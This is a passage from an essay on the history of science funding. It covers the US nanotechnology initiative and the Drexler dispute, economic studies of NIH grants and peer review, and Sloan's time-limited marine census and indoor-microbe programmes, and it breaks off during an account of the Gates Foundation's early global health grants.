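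Jones also disputed the story that chemists had hijacked the field. He estimated that only a quarter to a third of the world's nanotechnology research took place in the United States, and said the quarrel over Drexler hardly mattered in China, Korea or Japan. If fear among American officials had been the main obstacle, researchers elsewhere could have gone ahead. The comparison is imperfect because about 60 countries started similar programmes within a couple of years of the Initiative's launch and may have copied its priorities.

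The government had good reason not to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on an unproven proposal that some leading scientists rejected. Removing the feasibility study is harder to defend, because the study would have cost little and could have supported the critics' case. Fear of publicity explains its removal better than doubts about the chemistry do.

Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, considered what Drexler's side might have done differently. Open Philanthropy commissioned these histories partly because it was helping to build a field of research on risks from advanced AI. Muehlhauser compared molecular nanotechnology with cryonics, in which dead people are frozen in the hope that later medicine can revive them, because both fields grew unusually slowly. Early advocates of each sought a popular audience before doing much technical work. They were also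 dismissive of established scientists in neighboring fields, who might otherwise have supplied recruits and money. Chemists, like the low-temperature biologists who opposed cryonics, then worked to keep the newcomers out. Some of them wrongly suspected that press coverage had brought the newcomers large grants.

In behavioral economics, by contrast, Kahneman and Tversky spent years preparing one paper for economists' toughest journal. But Muehlhauser was very unsure that these mistakes had made much difference, and thought the doubtful feasibility of assemblers might entirely explain the slow growth. Better manners might not have helped Drexler much, because he had no assembler to show anyone, whereas Kahneman and Tversky could show economists experimental results. Muehlhauser called his findings rough impressions. He also dates the Initiative to 2003, the year of the Act, which makes the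 field's exclusion look more sudden than it was.

### The 2006 review

The National Research Council studied self-assembly and quickly concluded that it was feasible for materials and moderately complex devices. The reviewers then chose to consider the broader question of whether people could build manufacturing systems that assemble complex products with molecular precision, which revived much of the study that Congress had dropped.

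In a chapter of the National Research Council's 2006 report, the reviewers sided with neither camp. Drexler's calculations used accepted scientific knowledge, but experimenters had not demonstrated many of the key ideas. The reviewers thought nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions, speed, error rate or energy efficiency of his proposed systems. A computer model can show that a structure would be stable if it existed, but not how to build it. The reviewers said the arguments therefore did not yet amount to a research plan.

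They placed the work outside the mainstream of both science, which seeks new knowledge, and engineering, which usually designs things that people can build fairly soon. They compared it to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 analysis of space travel by rocket, which engineers later made possible, and to current studies of "space elevators", which nobody has built.

The report recommended funding researchers who could "produce experimental demonstrations that link to abstract models". It also suggested identifying a few basic experiments critical to the long-term goal, and proof-of-principle studies that would be useful in themselves. This was a reasonable way to make the research easier to judge, and funders could ask something similar of theoretical work on AI alignment. But the standard was demanding for Drexler's field, because building the tools for the decisive experiments was a large part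 of the problem.

Drexler read the report as saying that this direction of research deserved support. But Keiper wrote around the start of 2010 that no federal research money had gone to the kind of nanotechnology Drexler proposed, "not even toward the basic exploratory experiments" that the report had called for. Some interest returned later. The Foresight Institute's *A brief history of nanotechnology* (2016) mentions efforts by a US Department of Energy office to promote "atomically precise manufacturing", a newer name for Drexler's goal, though the institute judged that the overwhelming majority of federal money had gone to mainstream research. That year Open Philanthropy (2016) also interviewed Drexler and the scientist Adam Marblestone about the prospects and funding of such manufacturing.

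### Relabelling and real change

*"NANO" A GIGANTIC LABEL* quotes Drexler complaining in 2003 that scientists were relabelling work they had been doing for decades. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but it also quotes Mark Ratner, who had written an introduction to the field, telling the same reporter that researchers were using the name to dress up their research. Some researchers took the label reluctantly. Williams, for example, had named his group "Quantum Science Research" to avoid the word "nanotechnology", and said that he and his colleagues "essentially had to adopt it" once the public was using it.

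The government's accounts also contain evidence of relabelling. Agencies counted $255 million of existing research as nanotechnology in fiscal year 1999 and $270 million in 2000, before the Initiative had spent anything. If funding for this work had continued at $270 million a year, it would have made up about $4 billion of the $20.9 billion total.

Some of the later growth also came from existing funds. Spending rose by about $140 million in 2002, and officials told the National Research Council that 25 to 30% of the rise came from agencies reclassifying or reallocating existing research funds. For 2003 the government requested a further increase of $105 million. The officials said that only the increases for the NSF and the National Institutes of Health, which totaled $24 million, included any new funding. More than three-quarters of the requested rise must therefore have come from money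 the agencies already had.

The officials did not distinguish between reclassifying existing research and reallocating money to different research. An agency that files an old catalyst project under "nanotechnology" changes only its records. Scientists' work changes if the agency ends that project and funds research on nanoscale electronics instead. New money does not prove a change in direction either, because a chemist can use a larger grant to do more of the same work.

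The evidence for change in the field's institutions is better. The Initiative planned ten research centres, each with about $3 million a year for five years, and in 2001 it spent $76 million on instruments and other research infrastructure. By 2013 there were nearly 100 interdisciplinary centres, according to Physics Today's *US nano thrust tilts toward technology transfer* (2013), and many more universities offered courses. Agencies also paid for research on whether nanoscale materials harm people or the environment. The historian Cyrus Mody said the Environmental Protection Agency had a solid group working on nanoscience, and he thought the group might not have existed without the Initiative.

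It is much harder to say which discoveries depended on the programme. Physics Today reported that advances due to the Initiative were difficult to separate from those that would have happened anyway, and the 2006 reviewers decided that they lacked the means to assess its scientific output fully. Part of their problem was that the size-based definition covered so many disciplines that no single group of experts could judge the results.

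Annual spending peaked at $1.9 billion in 2010 and fell to about $1.5 billion in 2015. By 2013 fewer researchers presented their ideas as "nano", and officials also found the label less useful. Thomas Kalil, who worked on technology policy at the White House, said that nanotechnology had become "too broad a category" for close collaboration. In 2010 the Initiative began organising work around narrower subjects, such as solar energy, electronics and sensors.

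## Measured effects of larger and more targeted grants at the US National Institutes of Health

The NIH funds so many scientists that economists can compare those who received more money, or money tied to a topic, with similar scientists who did not. Most applicants propose their own projects, but the agency also issues calls for proposals on specific topics. Its main award, the R01, accounts for more than half of its grant money and usually lasts four or five years.

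### The price of a new topic

In 1934 Simon Flexner predicted that a planned programme would tempt scientists into new areas for the sake of grants. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used NIH funding calls from 2006–2009 to estimate how much grant money it takes to get scientists to change topic, and found that even a small change takes a lot.

He measured the distance between a scientist's past work and a call using software that the National Library of Medicine uses to find related articles. The software breaks each text into topics and gives a topic more weight if the text mentions it often and if it is rare in the medical literature. It then multiplies each topic's weights in the two texts and adds up the results to get a similarity score. A shared mention of DNA barely raises the score, because so many papers mention DNA, while a shared mention of biofilms raises it more.

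Myers measured how similar each call's objectives were to the abstracts of scientists' earlier papers, across more than 20 million scientist-call pairs. Only about one pair in 1,800 led to an application. He compared how much the chance of applying rose with similarity and with the money on offer. Because generous calls also attract more rivals, he estimated how many competitors each scientist would have expected and held that number constant. In one version of the model, a one-standard-deviation increase in similarity raised the chance of applying by about 17.5 in 10,000, compared with about 4 in 10,000 for a one-standard-deviation increase in money.

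The abstract of Myers's 2018 working paper, as reproduced in the Marginal Revolution blog post *The elasticity of science*, says that moving a scientist by one standard deviation takes "a four-fold increase in funds, an extra $1 million per year". The abstract of the published version says only that a small change requires "a substantial amount of funding", though the online appendix keeps the fourfold figure. In the 2018 version, the costs and benefits of targeted and untargeted research looked quite similar, but by 2020 Myers thought that the extra cost of targeting might be more than offset because more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants.

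Suppose a virologist has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. In Myers's illustration, a monkey trial of a dengue vaccine would be unusually similar to her last project, while a monkey trial of a vaccine against a relative of HIV would have an average degree of similarity. If she could expect about $330,000 a year for the dengue trial, the baseline implied by the working paper's figures, the agency would have to offer about $1.3 million a year to make the other trial equally attractive. That is an extra $5 million over five years, even though both projects test vaccines in monkeys.

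The estimate combines the cost of new equipment (a single biomedical laboratory instrument often costs more than $100,000), the loss of skills and scientists' own preferences, so a funder can't use it to decide whether to offer equipment, training or something else.

A single average price may also mislead, because scientists' interest in a call falls steeply as its topic gets further from their own work. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to a call had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. In practice, the NIH pays far less than the fourfold price. In Myers's data, first-year awards from targeted calls were about 9% larger than other awards in the same research area, or about 22% larger than other awards to the same scientist. At those prices, a call will mostly attract people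 already working close to its topic.

How the agency picks its topics could bias the estimate in either direction. Staff told Myers that they often use calls to fill "portfolio gaps", meaning subjects on which the NIH has no active grants. Scientists may have been avoiding those subjects because they were dull or unpromising, in which case the estimate overstates the cost of moving itself. But Congress also presses for research on particular diseases, and the lobbying behind those requests tends to favour diseases with good scientific opportunities, which would make the estimate too low. Some applicants may also have relabelled old projects to fit a call, which would lower the estimate further.

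The study is less useful for judging whether scientists returned to their old topics, because Myers followed their papers for only five years after each decision. According to the American Council on Science and Health's summary of the working paper, lasting change would need much larger and sustained investment. The British grant recipients whom Madsen and Nielsen followed drifted back to their old topics once their grants expired. Together, this suggests that a short targeted programme changes what scientists work on temporarily more often than permanently.

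Newer work suggests that changing fields sets back even people with no laboratory or reputation to lose. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that doctoral programme applicants from other disciplines were at a disadvantage. A letter of recommendation from someone who published in the new discipline appeared to remove about three-quarters of that disadvantage. Students from other disciplines who enrolled were less likely to graduate than their peers, and no more likely to produce exceptional research. If a funder hopes to build a field from newcomers, supervisors and admissions committees may turn them away before any grant reaches them.

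*Become a better you* (2021) reports that scientists who changed direction more had larger gains in citations from their earlier papers to their later ones. But these scientists chose to change, and many presumably did so because they had a good idea. Scientists who change direction because a funder offers them money may do worse.

### The doubling of the budget

Between 1998 and 2003 Congress raised the NIH's annual budget from $23 billion to $39 billion in constant dollars, an increase usually called the "doubling". In the working paper *Does more money lead to more innovation?*, Lerchenmueller (2018) asked whether early-career scientists did better work as a result. He studied scientists who won their first R01 in 1995–97, before the increase, or in 2001–03, towards its end. Few of them could have timed their applications to benefit, because scientists usually become competitive for a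 first R01 about eight or nine years after they start publishing.

He matched each winner with about two scientists who had other NIH grants but no R01 yet. The matches were of the same sex as the winner, had similar numbers of papers and citations, did similarly novel work, and had employers with a similar record of winning R01s. The sample had 14,547 scientists, including 4,919 winners. He compared the winners' lead over their matches in the two periods. If a first R01 helped scientists equally in lean and rich years, the lead should have stayed the same.

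After adjustment for research area and other differences, a first R01 grant in the richer period was linked to 14% fewer papers over the next five years than one in the earlier period. Those papers received 16% fewer citations each and scored 9% lower for novelty. The novelty score reflects how often papers combined subject keywords that no earlier paper had combined, with more weight given to papers in influential journals. The declines were slightly larger after further adjustment for the size of each grant.

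The winners' output fell relative to that of the comparison scientists, but not in absolute terms. Their typical five-year total rose slightly, from about 18 papers to about 19, while the comparison scientists' total rose from about 5 to about 6. Winners therefore published about 3.5 times as much as their matches before the doubling and about 3.0 times as much afterwards, a fall of 12%, or 14% after the adjustments. Citations followed the same pattern, with winners staying at about 11 per paper while their matches rose from about 5 to 6.

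Novelty fell among the winners. It also fell among their matches, though by less, perhaps partly because new keyword combinations become scarcer as the literature grows.

Lerchenmueller's figures suggest that, for papers and citations, the decline came mostly from the comparison scientists doing better, although he writes that it did not. The comparison scientists had other NIH grants, and some may have won an R01 during the following five years. A richer NIH may have improved the alternatives to a first R01 without making the R01 worse.

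The agency's total research output did not fall either. The number of first R01s rose from about 1,200 a year to more than 2,000, so total papers could increase even if the benefit per grant was substantially smaller. Total papers and citations from these grants rose strongly at first, then levelled off after 2000. This looks like diminishing returns, which is less alarming than if the extra money had made scientists worse.

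### Did easy money make scientists cautious?

Lerchenmueller thinks scientists switched to safer projects. The NIH ranks applications against one another. If it funds only the top tenth, a scientist may need a bold proposal to stand out, and those with little chance of funding lose nothing by proposing something risky. If it funds a third, as it did by the end of the budget doubling, a competent and predictable proposal is enough. The best scientists can be most confident of meeting this lower standard, so they should become the most cautious.

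He first considered whether the agency had funded weaker people. The winners' earlier records looked similar in both periods and predicted success about equally well. He also argued that if the extra money had gone to poorer projects, the decline should have been similar among strong and weak scientists, but it was 1.7 to 3 times as large among the top fifth as among everyone else.

This is suggestive, but the margins of error for the two groups overlap on all three measures. The number of papers fell slightly less for the top tenth of scientists than for the top fifth as a whole, which doesn't fit the theory well. Lerchenmueller also had no direct information on how risky the projects were. Caution would explain a drop in novelty better than a drop in the number of papers, because safe projects should produce publishable results more reliably.

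Competition for renewal is a rival explanation that he did not test. Scientists who won their first R01 in 1995–97 had to seek renewal between about 1999 and 2002, while the budget was still growing. Those who won theirs in 2001–03 had to seek it between about 2005 and 2008. By then medical schools had built many new laboratories and needed grants to fill them. They committed $15 billion to research facilities between 1998 and 2007, up from $3.2 billion between 1990 and 1997. Applications increased so much that success rates had fallen back to their earlier level by 2007. The later winners may have become cautious because they expected money to be scarce, and they may have spent more time writing applications.

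Competition seems to encourage caution in some settings. Serrano Velarde (2018), in *The Way We Ask for Money*, found that when competition for project funding rose, applicants in several disciplines put more emphasis on making sure their projects would succeed. Lerchenmueller's theory predicts the opposite, though what applicants write may differ from what they do. The renewal explanation also has a weakness, because the comparison scientists needed grants in those lean years too and still published more than their predecessors.

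Among the winners, an extra $100,000 a year was associated with about 6% more papers and no difference in novelty, so the size of individual grants was probably not the problem. The evidence is therefore much better on what happened to a group of scientists during a boom than on why it happened, and it doesn't show that larger grants make research less novel.

### How reviewers treat risk and novelty

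If renewal pressure does make scientists cautious, they may have good reason. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) studied 103,164 periods of R01 and equivalent funding between 1980 and 2015 to see which grants the NIH renewed. They measured each grant's risk in four ways, based on the papers it produced, and compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth.

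Renewal rates were 11.1 percentage points lower for grants whose papers disrupted existing knowledge rather than consolidating it, and 9.5 points lower for grants that produced extreme results, whether great successes or failures. They were 6.9 points lower (about 15% of the renewal rate) for scientists who had moved away from their own earlier work, and 4 points lower for those who worked on subjects far from their peers'. These gaps were larger for inexperienced investigators, the group Lerchenmueller studied.

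The penalty for changing direction helps explain why Myers found it so hard to get scientists to change subjects. A virologist who accepts a targeted grant has to learn a new subject and may also find it harder to renew the grant five years later. Some of the $1 million a year could compensate for that risk. If so, a funder might persuade scientists to switch for less money by promising a second grant.

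Azoulay and Greenblatt could not see rejected first applications or reviewers' scores, and their data cannot prove that risk caused the lower renewal rates. They also measured risk by results, and a reviewer who declines to renew a string of failures may be judging the work correctly. They accept that some penalty for risk is reasonable, but suspect that it is too large because it was steeper in newer areas of research, and because patents cited the later papers from risky grants more often when the NIH did renew them.

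Novel grants, by contrast, were renewed more often than others in the same data. A grant can be novel without being risky, as when a laboratory applies a reliable technique to a gene nobody has studied. *NIH funding and the pursuit of edge science* (2020) also found that papers with novel ideas were more likely to have NIH support than less novel ones. However, the support came with a delay, and papers that built on very recent ideas received it less often.

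Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment on reviewers in an American medical school's competition for research on hormone-related disease. They randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 researchers at the school, which produced 2,130 scores. The reviewers and applicants did not know each other's identities.

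Scores rose with novelty up to a point, then fell for the most novel proposals. This fits the other two studies fairly well, as reviewers seem to prefer moderate novelty. Boudreau and colleagues could randomise who read a proposal but not how novel it was, so they could not rule out that highly novel ideas were worse on average. Their competition also took place at a single school, and its reviewers scored short initial ideas, whereas NIH panels judge full applications.

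The experiment gave stronger evidence about expertise because it randomly assigned reviewers to proposals. Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own field, with a difference of 1.1 points on a ten-point scale between near and distant reviewers. Boudreau and colleagues think this is because experts notice more flaws. They found no sign that reviewers were protecting their own interests.

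When specialists score proposals in their own field harshly, a generalist funder has trouble comparing fields. If specialists review a small field's proposals and outsiders review another field's, the small field may look worse for no good reason. Sending everything to outsiders would avoid the harsh scores, but the outsiders might miss real mistakes.

### Longer grants that tolerate failure

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private charity, funds biomedical scientists for longer than the NIH and leaves them freer to choose their projects. According to the economic theory behind such grants, people will try risky ideas if a funder tolerates early failure and rewards long-run success. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso tested this by comparing eminent scientists funded by Hughes with others funded by the NIH. According to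 Myers and Tham's summary, the Hughes scientists produced more high-impact papers and more low-impact ones, and were more likely to change direction.

Greater risk-taking should produce both more hits and more failures. Merely picking better scientists should produce more hits and fewer failures, so the extra failures are stronger evidence of risk-taking than the extra hits. But Hughes grants are longer than R01s and have fewer conditions, and Lerchenmueller notes that they are worth two or three times as much. The comparison cannot show which of these differences mattered, and it covers only elite scientists, most of whom would probably have done well anywhere.

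In Myers and Tham's survey, professors considered hypothetical grants that varied independently in length and size. Longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks, perhaps because an untenured professor's job could end before the grant does. Professors at every career stage said they would put less emphasis on speed if the grant was longer. Larger grants made them more likely to expand existing projects, while smaller ones made them more likely to choose work further from their current research. Neither length nor size affected how much they would focus on the accuracy or reliability of their results.

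On average, the professors would give up only about $50,000 of a grant to extend it by a year, and they valued a 1% increase in money almost four times as much as a 1% increase in time. A funder that offered longer grants with less money might therefore attract an unusual group of applicants.

These small responses contrast with a survey of scientists funded by Fast Grants, a programme that made decisions very quickly. Azoulay and Greenblatt report that 78% of them said they would change their research programme significantly if funders' demands did not constrain them. The two surveys asked about different things. A laboratory with one somewhat longer grant still depends on all its other funders, whereas the Fast Grants scientists were imagining no such dependence. The Hughes scientists were closer to the second case, which may be why their work differed so much from that of scientists on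 R01s.

### How scientists adapt to their funders

Scientists can respond to a funder without changing topics or dropping risky work. Grit Laudel's *The art of getting funded* (2006) used interviews to compare the strategies of experimental physicists at Australian and German universities. The strategies differed between the two countries, which had different funding conditions, and between top scientists and others. Laudel found that adapting to funders affected the content of the research, including its quality and originality. She expected the same in other expensive fields where scientists had come to depend on outside grants instead of regular university money. Biomedicine fits that description, but she did not interview biomedical scientists.

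Morris and Rip (2006), in *Scientists' coping strategies in an evolving research system*, found that life scientists in the United Kingdom could soften the effects of research policy through their own compromises, and that they planned many of their strategies in advance. Laudel (2023), in *Researchers' responses to their funding situation*, sorted such strategies by whether researchers try to change the funding available to them, seek money differently, use it differently or change the research itself. For instance, a laboratory might use equipment bought for a safe project to test a risky idea. NIH records would show only the safe project until the risky one produced a paper, so studies based on grants and publications may underestimate how much freedom scientists keep.

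## Sloan programmes with a planned end: marine life and indoor microbes

Since its early support for cognitive science and behavioral economics, the Sloan Foundation has often started research programmes that it expects to close after about a decade. One was the Census of Marine Life, an international survey of the oceans that ran from 2000 to 2010. Another, which ran from 2004 to about 2019, was meant to create a field devoted to the microbes that live in buildings. Researchers in both programmes knew that Sloan's funding would end and had time to prepare.

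### Why Sloan leaves

Adam Falk, Sloan's president, said in an interview with The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *The Sloan Foundation Supports Science and Economics Research* (2018), that the foundation most likes to enter new fields where techniques from one discipline are moving into another and few funders know what to make of the work. He thought its greatest contribution to behavioral economics was "to be there at the beginning when nobody was supporting it". Sloan was giving away about $80 million a year, so it could not keep funding every field it had started and still start new ones.

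First Principles, a science website, also reports that Sloan looks for areas that the large agencies overlook. It adds that programmes change partly because their directors retire. A typical programme lasts five to ten years.

Many foundations that intend to exist forever have funded time-limited programmes since the late 1990s, according to *Exit Strategies* (2017). They set end dates in different ways. The Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation expected from the start to end its marine microbe programme, but Inside Philanthropy's *How a Major Research Funder Decided to Wrap Up its Longest-Running Science* reports that staff chose the end date mainly by asking whether the programme had met its goals.

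One objection to a fixed end date is that it favours work that can produce results by then. A team can much more safely promise to list species within ten years than to explain why those species live where they do. The Census offers some evidence on this.

### Counting life in the oceans

The idea for the Census of Marine Life came from Fred Grassle, a marine ecologist at Rutgers University who had helped write a 1995 National Research Council report on how to study the variety of life in the sea. The government did not act on the report, so in 1996 he approached Jesse Ausubel, a Sloan programme officer. In *Toward a Census of Marine Life*, Ausubel describes a first meeting of about twenty fish experts in California in March 1997. The plan was then a census of fishes, but the more than 300 scientists who attended workshops over the next two years pressed for a survey of all marine life.

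Sloan committed about $78 million of an estimated total of $650 million, or about 12%, according to the Sloan Foundation's *Census of Marine Life*. This money paid for committees, meetings and other organisation, while the scientists had to raise money for the research itself from governments and other sources (Cressey 2010, *Marine biology*). A steering committee of scientists chose the topics and invited people to lead the projects, without an open call for proposals. This saved scientists a lot of writing but led to complaints that outsiders had no chance to take part. National agencies still reviewed the projects in their usual way before funding them.

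*Making Marine Life Count* (Williams, Ausubel and colleagues, 2010) counts nearly 500 contributors, including some that gave help in kind. On these figures, about seven dollars came from elsewhere for every dollar from Sloan. That ratio overstates how much new research Sloan caused, because the projects raised most of their research money from their usual funders, who would have spent some of it on marine biology anyway.

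The best evidence of how much the Census added to research that would have happened anyway comes from an unnamed scientific reviewer who read four projects' renewal proposals in 2006. In the *Review for Sloan Foundation*, the reviewer admits to having doubted earlier that year that the Census deserved much credit for new work, but changed position after reading the proposals. A project to track animals along continental shelves seemed to have originated entirely within the Census. The Arctic project probably would not have existed without it, though some of the expeditions would have gone ahead. Research on the deep abyssal plains depended least on the Census, but the Census had made it much more ambitious. The projects wrote these proposals to win more money, so the reviewer's judgements may overstate the Census's contribution.

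Vermeulen (2013), in *From Darwin to the Census of Marine Life*, found that Sloan was willing to support basic research, but other funders wanted practical applications, and the scientists felt pushed in that direction. She drew on interviews and on meetings she attended between 2005 and 2010.

By the end, about 2,700 scientists from more than 80 countries had taken part in some 540 expeditions and published 2,600 papers. *A Census of Marine Biodiversity Knowledge, Resources, and Future Challenges* counts at least 1,200 species new to science, with more specimens still awaiting study. The Census also built the Ocean Biogeographic Information System, a free online database of where people have found each marine species. It held about 30 million records from more than 800 collections, many of which came from other projects.

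### What ten years left out

The Census aimed to assess the diversity, distribution and abundance of marine life. Pauly and Froese (2010), in *A count in the dark*, say it added much to knowledge of what lives where but fell short of its goal of estimating abundance. Vermeulen thought a full count clearly could not be done in a decade. A separate project to predict the future of marine animals also struggled, partly because scientists knew too little about past and present populations to build good models.

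Some of these omissions were deliberate. The planners left out the deep ocean trenches because the cost and the limits of the technology made useful results by 2010 unlikely. They also encouraged six pilot projects to expand around the world, but a study of the whole Gulf of Maine ecosystem was too thorough to repeat globally in the time available. The trenches most clearly support the objection to fixed dates, since the planners gave the deadline as a reason for leaving them out. But trenches would have been expensive to survey under any timetable, and abundance is hard to measure however long the funding lasts.

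The Census funded some slow or unfashionable work despite its deadline. Its ten years were about twice the usual length of an NIH R01 grant. The first research project it funded set out to reconstruct marine animal populations over 500 years or more, and the project's historians used sources such as the prices on old restaurant menus. The Census also supported taxonomy, the identification and classification of species, which Vermeulen says was extremely difficult to fund.

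### After the Census

The Census's leaders had planned three legacies: a better system for observing marine life, the database, and centres of excellence for studying marine biodiversity. In 2006, with four years left, Sloan's reviewer complained that the four projects gave these legacies very uneven attention.

The database had a new host before Sloan left. *Toward a new data standard for combined marine biological and environmental datasets* reports that the member states of UNESCO's Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission adopted it in June 2009, more than a year before the Census released its final results. Its secretariat moved into a commission office in Oostende, Belgium. The US Office of Naval Research and the National Science Foundation had helped pay for the database from early on, so public agencies already had a stake in it. Vermeulen points out that the database will last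 only if people keep maintaining and updating it.

Much of the research continued under other names. When the Census ended, Williams and colleagues reported that two animal-tracking projects had joined forces and supplied technology for a new Ocean Tracking Network. Six deep-sea projects were combining their results, and a team at Dalhousie University planned to continue the work on future populations. But this was a list of intentions from people who had run the Census. *Global marine biodiversity in the context of achieving the Aichi Targets*, a later and more independent source, confirms that polar and deep-sea researchers kept collaborating across borders. It also notes that most research funding goes to topics of national interest.

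That was a problem for the Census's successors, because Sloan had paid for international coordination, which national governments have less reason to fund. Williams and colleagues regretted not putting more effort into national and regional committees, whose scientists would still be advising their governments long after the programme closed.

In January 2021, more than 230 people attended an online symposium marking ten years since the Census ended. They discussed why the world needed a new programme like it, according to the Consortium for Ocean Leadership's *Observing Life in a Changing Ocean* (2021). Governments had paid for much of the research all along and an intergovernmental body had taken on the database, but it seems nobody had taken over Sloan's job of organising a worldwide survey.

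### Bringing microbiologists into buildings

The second programme started with two groups that had seldom worked together. Microbiologists had begun to identify microbes by sequencing their DNA, which reveals many species that will not grow in a laboratory dish. They had used the method on soil, seawater and the human body, but much less often indoors. Building scientists, who study things like ventilation and damp, had cheap new sensors but had paid little attention to living things. A study of an office might therefore cover its bacteria or its airflow, but not both.

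Sloan awarded $51 million in grants, ranging from $3,500 to $2.5 million, with a median of $125,000. It paid for places where building scientists and biologists would have to work together. microBEnet's *Sloan Funded Projects* describes a centre at the University of Oregon for architects, engineers and biologists, and a shared archive with tools for analysing data. The foundation also paid for symposia at conferences that building scientists already attended. The organisers of one, in Eindhoven in 2015, wanted to "cross-fertilize" the two communities, according to the *Summary of Sloan symposium*. They introduced building scientists to molecular methods and asked which practical questions biologists should study.

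The Sloan Foundation's *Microbiology of the Built Environment* lists the programme's aims, which included common protocols and norms for collecting data, a research community that would "endure beyond the program's timeline", and dedicated funding from federal agencies. Sloan was therefore trying to influence the new field's epistemic norms and to find funders to replace it. These aims went further than those of its cognitive science grants, which had asked universities only to promote communication between disciplines.

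Some researchers did cross the divide. Stephens, who worked in a department of civil and architectural engineering, published a review in a microbiology journal, *What Have We Learned about the Microbiomes of Indoor Environments?* (2016). He sorted the recent findings into twelve themes and asked which of them went beyond what more than a century of growing microbes from buildings had shown.

### Papers and coauthors

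Counting the programme's papers took months. *Sloan-funded MoBE Reference Collection* (2017), published by microBEnet, the field's Sloan-supported website, describes how the site's staff first searched for papers in which grantees acknowledged the foundation. They then wrote to everyone who had ever received a grant, which almost doubled the total. The final list had 327 publications up to the end of 2017.

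In *Network analysis to evaluate the impact of research funding on research*, Hicks, Coil and colleagues (2019) used 307 of these to test whether the programme had created a community. They compared the funded papers' main authors with 698 scientists outside the programme who published often in the same journals. For each group, they recorded who had written papers with whom since 1999, whether or not Sloan had paid for the work.

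One measure was density, the share of possible pairs of authors that had written a paper together. Density reached about 10% among the funded authors and stayed below about 2.5% in the comparison group. Another measure was how often two people who had both worked with a third had also worked with each other. This peaked near 90% for the funded authors in 2012. For the comparison group, it had fallen to around 50% by 2018.

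Hicks and colleagues concluded that the programme had increased collaboration. Their comparison is weaker than it looks, mainly because of how they chose the two groups. Most of the funded authors qualified by writing at least two of the programme's papers, so they were very likely to be linked to one another. Authors in the comparison group needed only to publish often in the same journals, and they included a few neuroscientists and writers of news stories. The comparison group was also nearly twice as large, which tends to lower density, though not enough to explain a fourfold gap.

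The timing also fits poorly with the idea that the grants created the community. Allowing for the delay before publication, Hicks and colleagues dated the community's formation to about 2008–2010. But the number of new research grants began to rise quickly only in 2011, so most of them came after the community had formed. Perhaps the small early grants mattered most, or perhaps advances in DNA sequencing were already bringing the researchers together.

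The study also could not show whether microbiologists were working with building scientists, which was the programme's central aim. A dense network could consist largely of microbiologists writing papers with other microbiologists. Hicks and colleagues asked 80 funded researchers how much of their work belonged to each field, and 30 replied. They could not find a pattern in the published papers for classifying everyone else, so they gave up on the question.

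### After the building programme

In December 2018 Falk called indoor microbiology "a flourishing field". Sloan was still funding some of it, including a last grant to microBEnet that ran through 2019. microBEnet's *Network analysis of the Sloan-funded MoBE program publications* says the staff would use this grant to work on keeping the website going without Sloan's money.

Researchers have continued to study indoor microbes. The 2023 study *Built environment microbiomes transition from outdoor to human-associated communities after construction* describes microbes in buildings as widely studied in relation to health. McAlister, Blum and colleagues (2024), in *An interdisciplinary perspective of the built-environment microbiome*, brought together mathematicians, biologists, engineers and computer scientists. Both papers use a version of Sloan's name for the field, but two papers are too few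 to show how much research is being done or whether it depends on the community that Sloan funded.

It is also unclear how much of Sloan's money federal agencies replaced. The Environmental Protection Agency, NASA and the NIH joined Sloan and the Moore Foundation in sponsoring a study of the field by the National Academies, the parent body of the National Research Council. The agencies were evidently interested, but helping to pay for one report costs far less than supporting a field.

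Sloan continued to fund research on indoor environments but moved from microbiology to chemistry. By 2018 it was several years into a programme on the chemistry of indoor air and surfaces, which Falk expected to last about a decade. Building scientists who had learned to work with microbiologists could now apply for money to work with chemists.

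## The Gates Foundation and global health, 1999–2026

In 1999 Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates promised $750 million over five years to the GAVI Alliance, a new partnership that buys vaccines for poor countries. That single grant was nearly ten times what the Sloan Foundation would spend on the whole Census of Marine Life. The couple's charity, now called the Gates Foundation, became the largest private funder of global health.

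The foundation also funds American education and agricultural development, so for someone who studies a single disease it is a generalist funder. It entered a field that already had specialists and official bodies, including the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency that advises countries on health. These specialists and officials had their own priorities, and some objected to the foundation's.

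### Where the first $9 billion went

An early grant gave the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine $40 million for malaria work. Eleanor Riley, who co-directed the project, said the school normally considered $1–2 million a large grant. The school needed more financial and administrative staff to handle the money. Riley saw a benefit in the grant's size, because funders had always spread money for field trials across many institutions. Walgate wrote in *Bill Gates is opening windows on world health* that just three experts were making the key recommendations on about $550 million of the foundation's annual spending.

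In 2009, McCoy, Kembhavi and colleagues published the first detailed outside audit of the foundation's global health grants, *The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation's grant-making programme for global health*. They listed the 1,094 grants awarded from 1998 to 2007, worth $8.95 billion, using the short descriptions on the foundation's websites. When a grant fit several categories, they divided its value evenly among them.

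Research and development and basic science together received $3.27 billion, or 37% of the total. Most of that went to vaccines and microbicides, which people apply to the body to prevent HIV infection. Supranational bodies such as GAVI and the WHO received 40% of the total. Of the rest, 82% went to recipients in the United States and 5% to those in low- and middle-income countries. Universities in low- and middle-income countries won only 12 of the 231 university grants.

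Twenty organisations received 65% of the money, and one of them, PATH, a Seattle non-profit that develops health technology, received nearly $950 million. PATH's annual spending had grown from under $20 million to over $150 million in a decade. McCoy and colleagues asked whether some recipients were better described as agents of the foundation than as independent grantees.

The audit counted only the first recipient of each grant, as McCoy and colleagues acknowledged. GAVI, for example, passes much of its money on to poor countries. In a letter to the Lancet, the medical journal that had published the audit, a group of malaria researchers called this a serious flaw. Their letter, *Global health and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation*, stated that six of their programmes appeared in the audit as European or American but spent most of their money in developing countries. The researchers also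 denied the audit's suggestion that the foundation chose grants through personal networks without independent review.

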